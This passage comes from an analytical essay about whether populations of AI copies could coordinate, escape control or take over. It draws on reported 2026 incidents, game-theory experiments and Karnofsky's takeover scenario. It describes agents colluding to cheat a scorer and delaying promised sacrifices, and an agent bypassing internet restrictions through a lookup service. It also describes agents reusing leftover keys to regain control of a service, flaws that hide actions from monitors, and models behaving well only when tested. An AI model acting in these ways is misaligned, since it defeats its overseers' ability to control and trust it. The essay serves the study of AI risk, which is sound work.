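Most of this generosity required little of the agents. Posting a discovery takes few tokens, and many of the volunteers for risky experiments had almost used up their budgets or thought that the scorer would fail them anyway. Agents with more to lose were less willing. The agent that invented the reporting program removed its own copy minutes before submitting, because the program might have hurt the agent's score. Another promised to sacrifice its run and then spent two hours trying to delay, until a colleague pressed it to keep its word. But at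 least one agent with a very large remaining budget also gave in to such pressure.

Shared weights probably made the cooperation easier. About 95% of the attackers were instances of one internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents immediately understood messages that seem far too short to make sense, and the investigators suggest this may be because similar models were working on similar tasks. Two agents separately invented personal mailboxes, and other agents had set up a different board five hours before the main one. Thinking alike also has a drawback, since hardly any agent seems to have seriously questioned the mistaken belief about the scorer.

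The agents had also learned to cooperate during training. OpenAI had trained the internal model to work persistently and to collaborate with other agents through an official tool. Some agents improvised their own channels instead, and the training process rewarded them for it. Nobody told the agents to cooperate in July, but as copies of the same model they all had this learned tendency. This explains why they didn't free-ride, without assuming that they cared especially about their copies.

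Loyalty to copies just because they are copies has the least support. Agents wrote of helping "peers" and "the collective", and a few called their own actions altruistic. But they named themselves after their tasks, and the "exact duplicates" that formed teams were agents with the same task. About a tenth of the board's transcripts came from GPT-5.6 Sol, and the investigators describe no case of an agent favouring its own model over the other. Both models came from OpenAI, though, so the incident doesn't show whether agents from rival companies would have been as welcome. A better test would give copies conflicting goals, or mix them with other companies' models that share their goals.

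### Experiments with copies in games

Experiments can distinguish between these explanations more clearly than an accident can. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to prefer the name of whichever model they currently believe they are, so identical weights would not be enough to produce the preference. The paper acknowledges that the models may only be playing a role, although a role that a model nearly always plays could have the same effects as a real preference.

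*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tested cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. It told nine models how similar they were to the other player, on a scale from 0% to 100%, and found that this information can lead them to cooperate.

A purely selfish player could have a reason to respond this way. Suppose that players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and its victim gets 0. If the other player makes the same choice as you with probability *p*, your expected scores are

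cooperate: 3*p*

defect: *p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 − 4*p*

and cooperating is better when *p* is above 5/7, or about 71%. Decision theorists disagree about whether this reasoning is valid, because your choice doesn't cause the other player's. But a copy that accepts it will cooperate with other copies without caring about them at all.

In the experiment, versions of Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated even when they learned only that a similarity score existed, not what it was, so the models were not always responding to the similarity itself. The models were also told how similar the other player was, so the experiment doesn't show that they could recognise a copy by themselves. Each result comes from only ten samples per decision.

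Cooperation based on similarity became much harder with more than two players. The experiment tested this with a public goods game, and *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) uses a repeated version of it to study self-recognition. Players put money into a pot, which the experimenter increases and divides equally. If the pot doubles, each dollar returns 50 cents to the player who put it in when there are four players, but less than a third of a cent when there are 700.

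Cooperating was easier on the July board than in this game. A discovery posted there was just as useful to each agent however many others read it, and an agent gave up almost nothing by sharing it. The agents' success is therefore weak evidence about whether copies would make sacrifices for a large group, which open revolt might require.

### A shared aim that lasted a few days

Sotala's "perfect co-operation" requires copies to have the same goals and to trust one another. The agents on the board fell short of this even while they were all trying to cheat the same test. After one accidentally impersonated another on 13 July, they began signing important messages cryptographically so others could check who had sent them. At least 19 agents published keys for this, though one acted on a signature it hadn't checked.

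More importantly, the agents were trying to pass a test, and an agent that had submitted its answer had no further goal. Some accepted the end of their own runs for the group's sake, like the members of Shulman's superorganisms, but they did so to help find a way past a scorer. The investigators found many attempts to deceive automatic checks and very few to deceive people. Keeping a headquarters hidden, as in Karnofsky's scenario, would require deceiving people for months or years.

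A plan of that kind would also have to persist when the agents' instructions changed. After the incident, OpenAI tested how often a model would break into systems outside its ExploitGym task. It found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the software and standing instructions of ordinary ChatGPT. OpenAI calls such results preliminary, but they suggest the behaviour depended heavily on the conditions of the test.

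Even so, the work outlasted the agents that did it. The first agent's notes let its successor continue almost at once, and a later wave of agents found the board and adopted the signing scheme. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain control of OpenAI's software service. These agents could continue what others had started without a long-term plan or even the same weights. In a personal post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra called the incident "a major warning shot" and said it might be the last.

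## Faults and shutdowns that reach every copy at once

On 12 July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents stopped at the same moment, which can't happen to a human workforce. An operator can start or stop a thousand copies with one command, and because the copies are identical, they all have the same faults. Two other events that year show how quickly people can stop a widely used model, and how much keeps running when they do.

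### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which both ran on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defending computer systems. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from using either model, including its own foreign employees. The company announced the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that it was disabling both models for every customer. It couldn't cut off only foreign nationals because it had no reliable way to check people's nationality in real time.

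The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities for them and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic complied with the order but objected that the findings were no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every model the company tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

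Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved this on 26 June. TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'* reports that the Commerce Department then lifted the restrictions. They had lasted 18 days, and both models returned on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the reported technique over 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless programming requests than before.

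The order removed Fable 5 from the market within hours, but Anthropic's other models ran throughout, so most Fable 5 users could switch to a slightly older one. The software company Vercel, which gives developers access to many companies' models, also cut off Fable 5 for all its users. Vercel's *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* said the company didn't know whether the model would ever return, but that Anthropic's other models were still available.

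### OpenAI's pause in September

OpenAI itself chose to stop its models in September, after an agent in a training run got around the company's internet restrictions. On 20 September, the agent was given the task of identifying a person from clues in a blog post, using only a stored copy of the web. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, after several failed searches the agent discovered that the service its environment used to look up web addresses could reach the public internet, and it used this service to send questions to an outside chatbot. After the first useful reply, that the capital of France is Paris, the agent sent 18 more questions, 14 of which contained clues from its task.

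A monitor raised an alert, but the run didn't stop automatically as it should have, which caused confusion about whether to stop it. Staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert. According to Fortune (2026), procedures that OpenAI had announced a month earlier require staff to pause a run immediately if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

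OpenAI then decided to "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. By that wording, the pause didn't cover less capable models or answers that needed no tools. It probably didn't cover customers' use either, since OpenAI later described what it restarted as training and "internal inference". OpenAI also abandoned the model that had escaped, even though its training had correctly penalised the behaviour.

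Reports differ on when the pause began, and so on how long it lasted. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that it resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start on 20 September, the day of the incident. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) places the decision on 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that other agents had exceeded their instructions on federal websites. Both dates could be right if OpenAI stopped one run first and the others five days later, in which case the full pause lasted only about six days.

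Some agents kept working during the pause because OpenAI had teams of them try to break out of its restricted environments. They found several ways out, and OpenAI fixed the flaws before restarting training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, more than three weeks later.

### What an operator can do that an employer can't

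Employees locked out by their company can still talk to each other, consult a lawyer or join a competitor, but a paused AI instance can do nothing, and when it resumes it may have no way to tell that time has passed. The operator can also reverse the pause at any time. Anthropic still had Fable 5's weights throughout the suspension, so it could bring back the same model with a new filter. Because a mistaken pause only wastes some time, an operator can justify stopping its AIs on much weaker evidence than it would need to dismiss its employees.

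The lost time can still be expensive. After the July incident, OpenAI stopped the frontier models in its research clusters from doing work that involved running code. OpenAI says meeting its new security standards has brought "great cost and delays" to its research. It nevertheless paused again two months later and expects to have to pause in future.

The weak point in both of OpenAI's incidents was the time before anyone acted. In two and a half hours, 1,200 agents, the number that used the message board in July, do 3,000 hours of work, or about a year and a half of work for one employee. Stopping the agents afterwards can't undo some of that work. For example, it doesn't remove data or copies of themselves that they have already sent to someone else's computer.

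Neither event involved a model that was trying to stay switched on. The September agent was trying to answer a search question, and Fable 5 was suspended because of what users could get it to do, not because of any aim of its own. The shutdowns are good evidence that people can stop a whole population of copies that doesn't resist, but weaker evidence that they can stop one that has prepared for a shutdown.

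### Karnofsky's reply to the switch-off objection

In his Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky accepts that people could drastically reduce the number of AIs by attacking the few places where most servers are. In his scenario, the AIs prepare for this by behaving well until they have a hidden headquarters.

He argues that people might be unable to close such a base even after finding it. It could have enough weapons and human allies to make governments hesitate to attack it, as they do with many small countries. The AIs' intentions might stay unclear for a long time, or the AIs might divide themselves among many sites. They could also make a deal with a government that agreed to protect them, or threaten political leaders and the heads of AI companies. Such threats could be especially effective because a few people can order a shutdown, as they did in June and September, or decide against one.

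Karnofsky also expects people to depend on AI by then. If many of the AIs they relied on began to help the base, people could switch off the ones they caught, but would then get little use from their own servers and robots while the base kept growing.

A shutdown disrupts more work if it includes more models. Suppose AIs do 40% of a country's work, and one developer supplies a quarter of them. Switching off that developer's models puts at most 10% of the country's work at risk, and much less if its customers can move to a competitor. Switching off every model puts all 40% at risk, along with any human work that depends on it. Fable 5 had been available for only three days when it was suspended, so hardly any business could have come to depend on it. Its suspension is therefore little evidence of what a government would do if a shutdown would disrupt much of the economy. In September, President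 Trump said the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", although his government had ordered the suspension in June.

Karnofsky's reply depends on several assumptions that don't follow from AIs having human-level ability. AIs across the world must share an aim and coordinate without anyone noticing, computer security must stay poor, and people must give AIs control of valuable equipment before knowing whether the AIs can be trusted. Karnofsky states the shared aim as a premise, while the other assumptions are predictions about people as much as about AI.

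His prediction about security has held up well so far. OpenAI's test agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet, as well as ways to communicate across barriers meant to isolate them. METR and Redwood Research separately found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

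The same tests are also evidence against Karnofsky's argument, because the agents were working for the defenders. OpenAI found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while concealing their activity, and it repaired the weaknesses the agents found. One was in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, so the repair also protects many other companies. Operators could make escape harder by having many AIs search for flaws before any of them has a reason to exploit one, but this works only if the AIs report what they find.

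### Models that nobody can recall

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 because the weights never left computers that it or its partners controlled. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and run the model on their own hardware. The developer can stop offering the download but can't delete the copies other people have saved. A government could order cloud companies not to run the model, which would block its use on most large-scale hardware, but private machines and companies abroad would be much harder to control.

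Kimi K2.7, one of the models that reproduced Fable 5's exploit code in Anthropic's tests, comes from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which has published the weights of its Kimi K2 models. The June order could therefore take away the product but not the ability that had alarmed the government. That ability was minor, but this limit on shutdown orders would matter much more if a model with published weights could copy itself and keep its copies running. The tests described earlier suggest that models of 2025 couldn't do this in the real world.

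Publishing a model's weights weakens the switch-off defence because a shutdown order can't take back the ability to run the model, although anyone running it still needs chips. Publication doesn't make the copies a united population, since users give them different instructions and often train them further. A fault in one version need not appear in another.

### A thousand copies with the same blind spot

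If an agent sometimes misses a fault in a piece of software, an obvious remedy is to have more agents check it. How well this works depends on whether they miss the same faults. Suppose each of ten checkers misses 10% of faults. If their misses are unrelated, the chance that all ten miss a particular fault is

0.1^10 = 0.0000000001,

or one in ten billion. If the checkers are identical and always respond in the same way, they all miss the same 10%, and the last nine add nothing.

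Real checkers are somewhere in between. The table assumes that some of each checker's misses come from a blind spot they all share, and that the rest are unrelated.

| Share of misses due to a common blind spot | Faults missed by two checkers | Faults missed by ten checkers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 10% | 1.8% | 1% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 5% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

Even if only a tenth of the faults that each checker misses are missed by all of them, ten such checkers would let through about 100 million times as many faults as ten unrelated ones. Adding a thousand more such checkers would barely help, because almost all the remaining faults are ones that every checker misses.

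Copies of a model can give different answers by chance, and a copy that hasn't seen the author's reasoning may notice what the author missed. The reviewers in the Bun project worked this way. But chance variation doesn't help with a mistake that the model makes nearly every time. Seymour Cash's leniency in Anthropic's shop and the July agents' false belief about the scorer were probably mistakes of this kind.

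Using models from different companies gives less protection against shared faults than it would if their errors were independent. In 2025 Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models that chose wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same developer made especially similar errors, but so did the larger and more accurate models from different developers.

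*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, by Goel and colleagues, also from 2025, used a measure that allows for the fact that accurate models agree mostly because they are right. In simplified form, it is

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Two models that are each right on 90% of four-option questions would agree on about 81% of them even if their errors were unrelated. If they actually agree on 90%, their similarity is about 0.46 on a scale where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means complete agreement. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes are becoming more alike as the models improve. They also found that a model judging other models' answers tends to favour models that resemble it. A developer that uses one model to supervise another may therefore overrate both.

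The safer remedy is to combine checks that fail for different reasons. A block on network traffic, for example, doesn't depend on a language model's judgment, so it won't fail just because the model misses something. After the September escape, OpenAI added blocks at two separate layers, either of which would have been enough to stop the agent. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a similar combination of restricted environments, alignment tests and monitoring.

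Shared faults count both for and against the capped-capability argument. If an AI population had a thousand copies review its plan for a revolt, they could all miss the same flaw. People who relied on copies of the same model to detect the plan would have the same problem. A trick that works on one copy will usually work on the others, whereas someone who bribes one employee has to persuade the next one separately. The Amazon researchers' technique left every copy of Fable 5 vulnerable at once, although one new classifier then protected them all.

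### Immunity to disease and dependence on machines

Digital minds can't catch biological diseases or starve. This matters most in scenarios where AIs develop a biological weapon, which Karnofsky includamong the ways they might overpower people. The risk of infecting its own members might deter a human group from releasing a dangerous pathogen, but it wouldn't deter AIs, which could also keep working while hospitals, governments and armies lost staff.

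A pandemic severe enough to destroy human resistance could also shut down most AIs within days or weeks, because the people who fell ill would include those who keep the AIs running. Data centres need electricity, cooling and people to replace broken parts. Power stations need operators and usually fuel. If the public supply fails, most data centres switch to diesel generators, which usually have enough fuel on site for a day or a few days before someone has to deliver more.

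The computers themselves can last much longer without attention. In 2018 Microsoft's Project Natick placed a sealed container with 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney, Scotland, where nobody could repair them for two years. They failed at one-eighth the rate of similar servers on land. Microsoft thought this might be because the container was filled with nitrogen and had no people inside to bump into things. However, the servers got their power through a cable from the shore, and they were ordinary machines that produced far less heat than modern AI hardware.

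AI chips fail more often. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta's 2024 technical report, lists 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on 16,384 H100 chips, about one every three hours. Faulty chips caused 148 of them, and faults in the chips' memory caused another 72. At that rate, there would be about 9 faults per 100 chips in a year. Software handled all but three of the interruptions without significant manual work by staff.

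Suppose AIs controlled 10,000 such chips with a secure supply of electricity, lost 9% of them every year and couldn't replace any. After five years they would have about 6,200 left. At Epoch's rate of 15 digital workers per chip, the number of workers would fall from 150,000 to about 93,000. The loss could be smaller, since a restart fixes some faults, or larger, since pumps and power supplies also break and old chips may fail more often. Failures disrupt running a model less than training one, because a broken chip stops only the instances that use it.

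Lack of fuel could stop an unattended data centre in days, while a lack of replacement chips might take years to matter. Solar panels and batteries could keep a smaller site going without fuel deliveries, but making new chips requires factories, pure chemicals and thousands of specialised suppliers. AIs that were no more capable than people couldn't quickly replace all of that with robots.

A group of AIs that wanted to survive would therefore have a strong reason to keep people alive and working, at least until it had enough robots to replace them. This makes a pandemic an unlikely first move for AIs that plan sensibly, though not for AIs that misjudge how much they need people or don't care about surviving. Their need for people offers less protection against coups and blackmail, which would leave the engineers in their jobs. AIs could also threaten to release a pathogen, but the threat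 would be less believable if everyone knew that the AIs needed people to run the power stations.

### Copies in the hands of the overseers

To find out whether they can trust an AI, overseers can copy it and put each copy in the same situation, changing one detail at a time. They can also stop a copy halfway through a task, or run it again from a saved point without it knowing about the earlier attempts. An employer who wants to know whether to trust an employee can test only one person, who remembers every test.

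OpenAI has used this method on a model built for long tasks. After the model took unwanted actions inside the company, OpenAI turned those failures into tests, and found that improving the model's results on them also improved its behavior in real use. OpenAI's models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so it trained this one to remember them. It also built a monitor that reviews each session as a whole and can pause it. To check the monitor, OpenAI replayed some earlier sessions in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity.

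Repetition can also reveal rare faults. If a model does something dangerous in one of every thousand runs of a certain task, a single trial will almost certainly miss it. With 3,000 independent runs, the chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − 0.999^3000 = 95%.

The result of testing one instance applies to every instance with the same weights in the same conditions. An employer could not learn as much about a thousand employees by testing one of them.

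Overseers can often read a model's private reasoning too. But Fortune notes that researchers, including some at Anthropic, have found that this reasoning doesn't always reflect the model's real motives. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company designs its training to make models less likely to learn to lie in their reasoning.

Replays and repeated tests have a similar weakness, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. The agent that escaped in September had guessed that its task came from BrowseComp, a public benchmark of difficult web searches. It downloaded the benchmark's questions and scoring program from the stored copy of the web and looked there for the answer. A model that can identify its test so precisely could also learn to behave well only in tests, and running 3,000 more copies of the same test wouldn't reveal that.
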